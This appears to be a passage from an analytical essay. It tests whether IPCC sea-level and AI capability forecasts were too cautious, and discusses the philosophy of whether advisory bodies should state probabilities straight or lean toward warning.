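| 2007 | 18–59 cm | Recent extra flow held constant |
| 2013 | 26–82 cm | Some rapid change included, but not the instability that could add tens of centimeters |

Under high emissions, most upper estimates from individual studies are higher than the IPCC's. Garner and colleagues conclude that the IPCC has tended to err on the side of least drama. They also give more innocent explanations. For example, the IPCC prefers models that may respond too weakly to changes in the ice, and studies report different parts of the probability range.

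The second can matter a lot. For very high emissions, the IPCC's 2013 "likely" range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 52 to 98 cm. If that range holds exactly 66% of the probability and the distribution is bell-shaped, 98 cm is the 83rd percentile. Many other studies report the 95th percentile, which would be about 115 cm for the same distribution. A reader who compared 98 with 115 would mistake the difference in percentiles for excess caution.

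This cannot explain estimates of 2 meters or more, but those estimates may be wrong. Garner and colleagues compare projections with other projections, and the actual sea level in 2100 won't be known for 74 years. The upper estimates also fell from 1.3–1.8 meters in the 1980s to 0.6–0.9 meters in 2007, then widened to 0.5–2.5 meters after 2013. The 2007 report came out when published estimates were at their lowest, so some of its caution came from the literature it reviewed.

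Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf of Tulane University compared the sea-level projection in the IPCC's 1996 report with the observed rise. The report had projected almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and the sea rose about 9 cm, according to Tulane's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025). But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm.

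These figures imply that the IPCC overestimated the other contributions by about 1 cm, which offset part of its error on ice sheets. The total was nearly right partly by luck. The figures support both Törnqvist's view that the early projections were remarkably good and the narrower complaint that the IPCC underestimated the ice sheets' contribution.

The longer record also shows that the 2001 projection of sea-level rise, under 2 mm a year, was too low, but probably by less than early comparisons suggested. According to Tulane University, the rate of rise doubled over the 30 years. If it did so steadily while averaging 3 mm a year, it went from about 2 mm to 4 mm a year, and averaged about 2.4 mm between 1993 and 2006. The review that Brysse and colleagues cite had put the rate for those years at 3.3 mm.

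Regional tests show errors in both directions. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo filtered natural variability out of the observations and found that the projections agreed with them over 96% of the ocean's area, using a 90% confidence interval. The projections tended to overestimate the rise from added water, including melting ice, so even the complaint that projections underestimate ice's contribution does not hold in every comparison.

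The record gives fairly good support to the claim that the IPCC was slow to recognize how much ice sheets could contribute to sea level rise, but much weaker support to the claim that climate scientists understate alarming findings in general. The ice-sheet errors all involved one poorly understood system, and later reports reused assumptions from earlier ones, so the errors do not count as several independent confirmations.

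### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a full list of projections, chosen before anyone knows the outcomes. Otherwise, researchers can pick examples that fit whichever bias they expect, underestimation or exaggeration. They should also decide in advance which direction counts as more alarming for each quantity and how to score an omission, such as the acceleration of ice flow left out of the 2007 projections.

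The test must hold emissions fixed at their observed level, because climate scientists are not responsible for failing to predict the economy. Let *O* be the observed change and *M*(*E*) the change that a model gives for emissions *E*. If the projection assumed emissions *E*ₚ and the actual emissions were *E*ₒ, the total error splits into two parts:

*O* − *M*(*E*ₚ) = [*M*(*E*ₒ) − *M*(*E*ₚ)] + [*O* − *M*(*E*ₒ)]

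The first bracket is the error from wrong emissions, and the second is the error in the climate science. Suppose a report projected 1.0°C of warming and 0.8°C occurred. The projection looks too alarming by 0.2°C. But if the same model gives only 0.7°C with the actual emissions, correcting for emissions reverses that verdict and shows that the science was too cautious by 0.1°C.

The number of independent projections also matters. If ten independent projections are each equally likely to be too high or too low, at least eight will be too low about 5% of the time, so that result would be reasonable evidence of a bias. But most lists of climate projections contain far fewer independent tests than entries. For example, a model with too little ocean warming also produces too little sea-level rise, so these two errors count as little more than one.

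Testing central estimates is also not enough, because the least drama claim is partly about extremes. If a range is meant to hold the middle 90% of the probability, about one outcome in 20 should exceed its upper end. Checking this takes many projections, and the most important extreme outcomes may be a century away.

| Study | How it chose its cases | Main gap as a test of excess caution |
|---|---|---|
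| Brysse and colleagues | Existing reviews, after the outcomes were known | No full list, and no consistent correction for emissions |
| Garner and colleagues | Every global sea-level projection they could find | Compares projections with each other, not with outcomes |
| Herrando-Pérez and colleagues | Nearly all calibrated terms in one report | No outcomes, and no record of which findings were alarming |
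| Hausfather and colleagues | Published temperature projections from 1970 to 2007 | One quantity, and no test of extremes |
| Törnqvist and Dangendorf | The IPCC's 1996 sea-level projection | A single report |

Hausfather and colleagues come closest, because they looked at many projections and corrected for the actual influences on the climate. But they too chose their cases after the outcomes were known, and temperature is the quantity climate models were built to get right. A low bias would be more likely in areas scientists understand less well, such as ice sheets and permafrost.

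Researchers who disagree about the "least drama" claim could test it without new climate science. They could take the projections in the IPCC's latest reports, agree now on how to score them, and publish the list before the outcomes are known. For quantities that change quickly, such as temperature and sea ice, they could have a first answer within 10 to 20 years.

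## Whether AI assessments have been too cautious

AI assessments are too recent for a fair test, which would require a full list of projections and scoring rules fixed in advance, as it did for climate assessments. Most of the dated forecasts in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues are for 2030, so nobody can yet score, for example, the forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of that year. But two of the forecasts, one about mathematics and one about the length of software tasks, can already be compared with events, and in both cases AI has advanced faster than forecast.

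### 88% on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to be hard for AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on it by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% by spring 2026. If the figures are comparable, AI passed the score forecast for 2030 about four years early.

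The forecast and the Panel's chart may not cover the same problems. The chart covers Tiers 1–3, while Bengio and colleagues say the forecast was about "undergraduate-level" problems. They say about a quarter of the benchmark is at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad, half needs graduate knowledge, and a quarter is research-level. If the experts were forecasting only the easiest quarter, they probably missed by even more, because a model that solves 88% of the whole set should do at least as well on its easiest part. Its score there could be as low as 52% only if all its failures were on those problems, which is hard to believe.

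The scoring may differ too. The Panel's chart shows the best published score, and a developer can raise a score by giving its model more computing power or several tries. Bengio and colleagues don't state which scoring rule applied to the forecast. Such differences could explain several points of the gap, but probably not all 33. The 88% score is also 13 points above the forecast for 2030.

The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but it is harder to say how bad it was, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's median is too low half the time. To judge how surprised they should have been, we would need the score they thought AI had only a 5% chance of exceeding, but the report gives only the median.

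At least one forecast came closer. The play-money prediction market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* implied a probability of about 57% that AI would reach 80% before the end of 2026. Its prices still implied a 16% chance that this would happen in 2025, so traders probably set them before that year was over. Someone who gives AI only an even chance of reaching 55% by 2027 must put the chance of 80% by the end of 2026 below 50%. But this is only one market, and it may have been lucky. Its traders may also have had newer evidence than the experts did.

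### Task length at a fixed success rate

For software, Bengio and colleagues started from tasks of about 30 minutes, which AI completed 80% of the time. They extrapolated from the trend of task length doubling every seven months, which would have AI completing projects that take hours by 2027–2028 and days by the end of the decade.

Anyone checking this has to keep the success rate fixed. METR's measurements for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, are almost 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. Comparing the 12 hours with the report's 30 minutes, which is an 80% figure, would wrongly suggest a 24-fold gain within months. At 80%, the seven-month trend predicted about 40 to 45 minutes for that month, so Opus 4.6 was roughly five months ahead. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released the same month, reached 47 minutes and was almost on trend. At 50%,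 where the report's starting point was 2.5 hours, both models were well ahead of the trend.

The summary of the UN Panel's report is unclear about the doubling time, but a chart in the report shows that task length doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. Progress on this measure therefore became about 1.4 times as fast, a difference that compounds quickly.

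| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| December 2027 | 5 hours | 19 hours |
| December 2030 | 190 hours | 4,200 hours |

The chart doesn't include a success rate, so the last column shows only what would follow if the faster pace also held at 80%. The column ends at about two years of full-time work, and a trend can easily stop holding long before that.

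Even the figure in the slower column is higher than the report's "days" suggests: 190 hours is about 24 eight-hour working days, or nearly five weeks. "Days" fits the start of 2030 better, when the same trend gives about seven working days. The wording may just be loose rounding, but it errs toward the less dramatic forecast.

The faster doubling began more than a year before the report's evidence ended, so part of it was already in the data. Bengio and colleagues used the six-year average, which was reasonable because a trend based on one year's handful of leading models is noisy. But a long average responds slowly to a change of pace, so it underestimates the current rate when progress speeds up and overestimates it when progress slows down.

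### What forecasters expected in 2022

The longest record of AI forecasts with known outcomes comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for several AI milestones, and the Institute later compared these forecasts with results up to mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI doing as well as it did.

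| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam across academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four, and the superforecasters, who have the better general record, were further off each time. This may be because superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before and to expect little change, which works well for most political questions but badly for a technology that improves several-fold a year.

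The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, overestimating how quickly green hydrogen would become cheaper and how quickly machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air would spread. A general reluctance to predict dramatic change would have led them to underestimate progress in both fields, so their errors about AI look more like a misjudgment of that technology in particular.

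Scoring the Institute's newer question about the Millennium Prize Problems will take more care. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, but the question also covers 2027 and 2030, and a fair score would use all three dates. One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* also calls the phrase "substantially assisting" highly subjective, and the Institute's clarification of it relies on the judgment of five expert mathematicians.

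### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Other forecasts have predicted AGI too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a historical tendency to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future, and forecasts that did so in the 1980s and 1990s were wrong. The review also reports that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a 2018 paper, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. Because 2047 was then 24 years away, the review leaves open whether the researchers had learned something or had returned to the earlier tendency.

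Revisions can reveal a bias before the outcome is known. If *p*ₜ is a forecaster's probability today that AI will reach some milestone by a fixed date, and the forecaster already uses all the available evidence, then the expected value of tomorrow's probability is the same:

E[*p*ₜ₊₁] = *p*ₜ

On average, new evidence should raise a forecast about as much as it lowers it. A forecaster who has to revise in the same direction year after year is probably reacting too slowly. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines around the end of 2025 and then shortened them sharply in 2026. Unbiased forecasts of an uncertain event move back and forth in roughly this way, though the changes are awkward for anyone who relied on the dates. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun asking its panelists questions from their first survey again, so it can check whether individual experts keep revising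 in the same direction.

The same scenario can also be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. Naam found AI doing much shorter tasks inside companies than the AI 2027 scenario implied. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz calculates that the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of that scenario.

The speed-up across the industry may also be smaller than the figure for Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's benchmark estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

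Benchmarks can also overstate practical effects. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster, although it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. They cite another in which an AI agent wrote working code that people had to spend considerable effort fixing before a real project could use it. Underestimating AI's score on a mathematics benchmark therefore does not make an assessment of its effect on jobs or the economy too cautious.

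Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. FrontierMath and the Olympiad have checkable answers, so an 88% score is compatible with their argument. Their position would be harder to defend if AI began to improve as quickly on open-ended work, but there are far fewer scored forecasts of that.

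### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

Some understatement needs no error by anyone. If a capability doubles every *d* months, then during a delay of *L* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, and its evidence ends before December 2025. At the launch of the UN Panel's report in July, Maria Ressa said that its numbers run through May and that this "already feels like a while ago", according to the UN's transcript.

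| | Growth in task length between cutoff and publication | Growth between cutoff and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 3.3 to 6.1 times |
| UN Panel | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 1.8 to 2.5 times |

The lower figures assume a doubling every seven months and the higher ones every 4.6 months. Most of the gap develops after publication, while officials are using the report. A reader who treats the February report's "30 minutes" as current today will be wrong by a factor of three or more, even if the figure was accurate when the writers recorded it.

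Scores on AI capability tests have kept rising, so out-of-date results understate what current models can do. Someone who compares an old report with today's models can mistake this error for excess caution, even though nobody held anything back. The climate record has less of this problem because a year-old sea-level figure is still nearly right.

In both the FrontierMath forecast and the tournament, however, the experts expected too little change, which delay cannot explain. A forecast for 2027 should already allow for progress after the survey, and the tournament's participants in 2022 had up-to-date evidence about 2022.

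### Private views and published words

If an assessment were biased toward calm, there would be a gap between what experts believe and what the assessment reports. The FrontierMath forecast shows no sign of one, because the low figure came from the experts' own survey answers, which Bengio and colleagues passed on. The tournament participants' forecasts were also too low, even though they didn't need a plenary's approval.

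People with short timelines were also surprised. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who belonged to the report's writing group, has long studied whether AI research could become a self-sustaining loop. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says AI is speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If even the people most inclined to expect acceleration underestimated it, the 2026 report probably didn't leave out a more alarming view that its writers privately held.

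The writing group also held mixed views. Kapoor and Bommasani were members, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. A text that all of them and Davidson could accept was unlikely to take a firm position on acceleration, but that is an effect of disagreement, which would have weakened a confident reassurance just as much.

The UN Panel's report is better evidence of cautious drafting. Its chapter on AI science says that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". The heading of the chart beside that sentence says frontier capabilities have improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024, and the chart shows a broad index of benchmarks rising by 15.3 points a year, up from 8.1. "Potentially" is a weak word for a change shown in the adjacent chart. It could be defended, because choosing the date of a break after seeing the data can make a change look sharper than it was. But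 the Panel doesn't give that reason, and it states the acceleration without qualification elsewhere in the report.

At the launch, Ressa said flatly that the pace was accelerating, and Bengio described progress as very rapid and accelerating. Ressa also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and explained that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. This is unusually direct testimony that the process held the text back. It does not quite show that the process held back alarming findings more than reassuring ones, as the least drama claim requires, because reassuring findings can be contested too. These 40 scientists would presumably have contested a claim that AI progress was about to stall just as strongly.

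### Anthropic's August risk report

The clearest gap between a private estimate and a public statement comes from Anthropic. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR later read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly exceed twofold.

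Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence may have been true, but it left out the uncertainty. An estimate so close to two leaves a substantial chance that the true speed-up was above two, which Anthropic ruled out by writing "not yet".

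The limit mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to faster progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. METR (2026) had also criticized the previous risk report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion and for overlooking the possibility of acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

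None of this is evidence about assessment bodies, because a company has motives that a group of experts seeking agreement lacks. It may have conflicting reasons to reassure regulators, impress investors or keep its methods from competitors. The METR assessment from November also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the gap between the two versions could partly reflect honest doubt about what the numbers meant.

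The UN Panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. If a company's public report leaves out the upper part of its estimate, an assessment body that relies on that report will also understate acceleration, however carefully it words its own findings.

### How much six misses prove

The four tournament questions, the FrontierMath forecast and the seven-month trend are six predictions that AI outperformed. If the predictions were independent, and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all six being too low would be 1 in 64, which would be strong evidence of a bias.

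They are not independent. Three of the six are about mathematics, and all of them depend on the same improvement in language models. If *n* forecasts all have the same correlation *ρ* with each other, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With six forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. The correlation here is a guess, but the six misses may well amount to little more than one large surprise, seen from several angles. The selection isn't neutral either, since people write about the milestones that AI reached early.

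The record is short, but it can support the narrow conclusion that experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and software tests with checkable answers. Assessments that relied on those experts made the same error. An official reading a forecast of progress on such tests therefore has some reason to expect the outcome before the median date. The record gives much less reason to adjust forecasts about practical effects, and almost none to conclude that AI assessment bodies share the aversion to drama that Brysse and colleagues see in climate science.

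Bengio and colleagues also cite expert forecasts that self-driving vehicles will still be in limited use in 2030 and that AI will consume 7.4% of US electricity by then. These outcomes depend on regulators, power grids and investors as well as on what models can do. Once known, they will be a better test of whether assessments have been too cautious than another mathematics benchmark, which would add little to the existing evidence.

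## Whether a body should lean toward warning

An assessment body leans when it states a higher or lower probability than it believes, because an error in one direction would do more harm than an error in the other. A body that raises its next forecast for some tests after learning that its experts underestimated AI progress on them is forecasting well, not leaning. Climate assessment bodies may sometimes have leaned toward restraint unintentionally. Whether an AI body should lean on purpose is partly an ethical question, and philosophers have argued about a version of it since the 1950s.

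### A precaution that costs 1 and averts a loss of 10

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would avert a loss of 10 if AI progress accelerates. If the probability of acceleration is *p*, the expected gain from buying the precaution is

10*p* − 1

which is positive when *p* is above 10%. The two groups in METR's 2025 pilot study fall on opposite sides of that line. At the superforecasters' 8%, buying the precaution loses 0.2 on average, and at the experts' 20% it gains 1. Yet the IPCC's "unlikely" (0–33%) covers both.

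A careful author would call 8% "very unlikely", and the upper limit of that term happens to match the break-even point. If the precaution averted a loss of 7 instead of 10, it would break even at about 14%, and the official could not tell from "unlikely" whether the probability was above or below that point, even if the author had chosen the most informative term.

Skipping the precaution when the probability is 20% is a worse mistake than buying it at 8%, because skipping it forgoes an expected gain of 1 while buying it wastes only 0.2. The formula already accounts for this difference, so a body torn between the two estimates doesn't need to print the higher one. An official who gives both estimates equal weight will use 14%, find an expected gain of 0.4, and buy. If the body also raises the probability because of the same losses, the official counts them twice. For example, if the body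 prints 16% when it believes 8%, the official pays 1 for protection worth 0.8.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the monkeys

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists must consider how serious a mistake would be when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

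Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but not for a doctor inoculating children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the answer may be wrong for one of them, and applying the strictest standard would give the vet the wrong answer. Jeffrey would have the scientist tell both of them the probability that the batch is free of active virus and let each decide.

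There is a strong argument for assessment bodies to state probabilities rather than lean toward warning, because they have many kinds of readers. One government's precaution may be worth taking if the probability of acceleration is above 10%, and another's only if it is above 40%. If a report puts the probability at 20%, both governments can tell whether to act, which they could not do if it only said "expect acceleration".

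Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 20% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 20%, so a value judgment is still needed. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He also admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, and it does not resemble ordinary science, where textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability. The second difficulty matters less for assessment bodies, because governments often want the probabilities that textbooks leave out. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* contends that Rudner's defenders have still not refuted Jeffrey.

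### Steele on rounding

Steele's 2012 paper *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revived Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which scientists have to report. Even if a scientist's belief is a precise probability, the report may allow only a few categories, such as medium or high confidence. A scientist whose belief falls between two categories has to choose one. Steele argues that choosing means guessing which policy each answer would lead to and judging how good or bad the results would be.

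The American intelligence scale shows how this could happen. An analyst whose estimate is 20% can choose either "very unlikely" or "unlikely", which have midpoints of 12.5% and 32.5%. If a precaution is worth taking only above 25%, an official who reads each term as its midpoint will take it after reading "unlikely" but not after reading "very unlikely". An analyst who knows this will find it hard to treat the choice of term as a technicality.

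Steele is right about words, but the problem shrinks as the scale gets finer. Rounding to the nearest percentage point moves an estimate by at most half a point, which matters only to an official whose break-even point is extremely close to the estimate. Rounding to the nearest five points is riskier, since it turns 8% into 10%, which is the break-even point in the first example.

Scientists may also be able to choose between categories without judging policies. *Science advice* (Blessenohl and Sarikaya, 2022) proposes that scientists say whatever they expect to make policymakers' beliefs most accurate. If a scientist believes the probability is 20%, the best wording is the one that leaves the official's estimate closest to 20%. Which wording is best therefore depends on how people interpret the words, which experiments can measure.

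Taken literally, though, Blessenohl and Sarikaya's rule seems to require lies in some cases, as they recognize. In the dual format, Budescu and colleagues' median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 17% and "unlikely" to mean 24%. An adviser who believed in a 20% probability would bring that reader slightly closer to 20% by writing "very unlikely (less than 10%)", which the adviser thinks is false. Printing "20%" would avoid both the lie and most of the rounding.

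### Betz and the frank scientist

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can give value-free advice without relying on precise probabilities. They can weaken a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a range, stating the assumptions on which a result depends, or saying only that an outcome is consistent with what they know. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells policymakers which consequences of each option she can rule out and which she cannot, and lets them decide how much risk to take. He sees the IPCC's guidance as a model because it matches the form of a statement to the state of the evidence.

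The philosopher Heather Douglas had already objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is another moral judgment. Betz replies that scientists can keep hedging until their statement is as secure as "plutonium is toxic", which officials rely on without questioning it.

Hedging in this way works better for avoiding false statements than for helping an official decide. A body could write that eight experts gave a threefold acceleration a median probability of 20% and ten superforecasters gave it 8%. Nobody would dispute that, but the official also needs to know how much to trust those forecasters. If the body writes only that the acceleration is "possible", it is almost certain to be right, but the official cannot tell whether the probability is above 10%. Somebody has to choose between a safer statement and a more useful one, and the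 choice affects what governments do. Betz shows that scientists need not claim more than they know, but does not show that they can decide how much to say without considering the effects.

Values can also affect a probability before anyone writes it down. Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* examines Eric Winsberg's argument that climate probabilities depend on models whose builders gave priority to socially important predictions, such as surface temperature. Nobody can now trace and undo all those choices. Parker accepts that values have some influence but thinks Winsberg exaggerates it, because modelers often make choices for practical reasons, such as already having the code for one process. Something similar probably happens in AI. Researchers know a lot about progress in mathematics and software partly because computers can check the answers, and a forecast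 of acceleration that relies on these data will reflect that convenience even if no forecaster wants to lean either way.

### The case for restraint

A body that hopes to advise governments for decades has more at stake than one forecast. If it warns whenever it sees a 20% chance of serious harm, the harm will not occur in about four in five cases, even if the body is perfectly calibrated. Critics will remember those warnings, as they remembered NASA's 1992 warning about Arctic ozone, and officials may ignore the next warning when it matters more.

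An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that climate advocates damaged the public debate by presenting uncertain risks as certainties. One example is a 2018 Guardian headline about having 12 years to limit climate catastrophe. The underlying IPCC report had given about 2030 as the deadline for holding warming to 1.5°C, a target that diplomats had chosen, not a threshold for catastrophe. The essay is polemical, and it concedes that activism around the target arguably worked, since large US climate investments followed. Even so, critics can easily attack a deadline like this once it has passed.

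This is a good reason to avoid exaggeration, but it does not justify stating a lower probability than the body believes. A body that thinks an outcome has a 20% chance but calls it "very unlikely" will look sensible four times out of five. If the outcome happens, the body will have misled governments about what they most needed to prepare for, and its credibility will probably suffer more than it would from a few false alarms.

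### The case for warning

Governments may be unable to correct the mistake of missing an acceleration. They can drop an unnecessary precaution after a year, but if AI begins to improve itself quickly, they may have no time left to prepare. The loss in the example could then be 100 instead of 10, and the precaution would be justified at any probability above 1%, including both 8% and 20%.

This is a powerful argument for taking precautions, but it concerns the size of the loss, not the probability. Someone who wants the body to raise the probability as well has to explain why officials cannot weigh the loss by its probability themselves. One plausible reason is that "unlikely" makes people think of reasons why an event won't happen. Another is that policymakers changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad in a study Blessenohl and Sarikaya cite. An honest 20% could therefore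 leave officials too calm. But if officials hear 20% as 5%, the body should find wording that conveys 20% rather than print 40%, which would mislead the officials who read numbers correctly.

It is also unclear which direction is safer. Jeffrey criticized the minimax rule, which chooses the option with the smallest worst-case risk. He argued that anyone who follows it is acting as if nature were hostile to their interests, and different people have different interests. A security official may most fear an acceleration that nobody prepared for, while a health minister may most fear needless restrictions that delay new medicines, and a body cannot lean toward both. Jeffrey accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but he was talking about how to act, and a government can act very cautiously on an uninflated estimate of 8%.

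Blessenohl and Sarikaya add a democratic objection, which applies equally to leaning toward restraint. If scientists adjust factual claims to suit their moral views, they influence policy without persuading anyone of those views, and officials can avoid this influence only by ignoring scientists altogether. Advisers' leanings may not cancel out. In one US survey, 81% of scientists identified with or leaned toward the Democratic Party, compared with 52% of the public.

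### Reporting straight and stating the stakes

Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, want scientists to be accurate rather than conservative or adventurous, and to convey effectively what their findings mean. Although Oreskes helped propose the "least drama" claim, she would remove the bias toward calm rather than offset it with a bias toward alarm.

A body can state the stakes in a separate sentence from the probability. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends identifying social values as separate premises of the advice. A body could write that the probability of acceleration is 20%, and then that if an unprepared government would lose ten times the cost of preparing, preparation is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. An official who thinks the loss would be three times the cost, or a hundred times,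 can change the second sentence and still use the 20% estimate.

The main weakness of this approach is that a hurried reader may take in only one of the two sentences. AI researchers may also know little about the economic or social losses that the second sentence describes, so the body might need to have other experts write that sentence, or to give several possible losses.

The consequences of error can still legitimately affect the body's work in other ways. It can study acceleration before less serious topics, publish a brief early, or report a poorly supported finding because the subject is important. Philosophers disagree about whether a body should require the same high standard of evidence for everything it reports. Ahmad Elabbar, in a paper on the IPCC, treats this as a question of justice where the evidence is unequal. An AI body that reported only well-studied effects would have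 little to tell countries where nobody has studied them.

### When readers know about the lean

If a body leans, readers will eventually notice and correct for it. Suppose the body believes the probability is 15%, and the precaution is again worth taking above 10%. The body prints 26% if it leans toward warning by doubling the odds, and 8% if it leans toward restraint by halving them.

| Policy | Printed figure | Reader who takes it at face value | Reader who corrects exactly | Reader who misjudges the lean |
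|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean toward warning | 26% | 26% | 15% | 8%, after dividing the odds by four |
| Lean toward restraint | 8% | 8% | 15% | 26%, after multiplying the odds by four |
| Report straight | 15% | 15% | 15% | 8% or 26%, after suspecting a lean that isn't there |

If readers know the exact size of the lean, they undo it and arrive at 15%, so it achieves nothing. If they know only its direction, they have to guess how much to correct. A reader who overcorrects ends up at 8% and turns down a precaution worth taking, which is the mistake the body wanted to prevent. The body could respond by exaggerating more, but readers would then learn to discount more.

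Blessenohl and Sarikaya doubt that policymakers could correct accurately for a lean even if scientists explained their values, since values can affect a claim in many ways and policymakers are not experts in the subject. A fixed rounding rule would be an exception. If a body announces that it always chooses the more alarming term when an estimate falls on a boundary, readers can easily allow for that.

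Reporting straight does not guarantee trust, as the last row of the table shows. Blessenohl and Sarikaya quote a warning that suspicious readers may adjust risk estimates for whatever bias they think they see. But a body that reports straight can truthfully tell those readers that no correction is needed, and a record of past forecasts could eventually support that claim. A body that leans would have to lie to say the same. The consequences of error should therefore affect the decision but not the stated probability.

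### What the UN Panel promises

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI favors straight reporting. It says its report seeks to be balanced, which it defines as evaluating the data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". It also describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which fits Jeffrey's division of labor between scientists and decision-makers. Many climate scientists would probably approve. In interviews for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen found that IPCC authors hold to the value-free ideal both when they advise policymakers and when they speak in public.

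The word "undue" leaves a little room for a bias that somebody considers justified, though the Panel probably didn't intend that. A larger gap is that the promise covers how the Panel evaluates data but not the other ways a report can tilt. The Panel says it focuses on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks instead of covering all of them, so its choice of topics could make the report pessimistic or optimistic even if every finding were accurate. A report could also give benefits and harms the same number of pages and still badly misstate the chance of acceleration.

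Maria Ressa's remark that the report is "the floor of our concern" further complicates the promise. If the report expresses only the minimum concern, readers should adjust upward, but she did not say by how much. Like the readers in the table who know that a body leans toward restraint, they have to guess by what factor.

The Panel also writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both agree with that sentence. Without a probability, nobody outside the Panel can tell whether it has kept its promise of balance.

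## Writing, dating and scoring a statement on AI acceleration

An assessment body that promises balance has to publish statements that somebody can check. A good one to practice on is the sentence in which Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that AI progress will slow, continue or "accelerate dramatically" by 2030. They add that there is "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely, but readers cannot tell how far apart the experts are. The part about acceleration amounts to this:

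> It is plausible that AI progress will accelerate dramatically by 2030.

The example below rewrites it as a forecast that an invented team of eleven experts publishes on December 5, 2026. The team's probabilities, marked with a dagger (†), are also invented.

### From "dramatically" to 122 points

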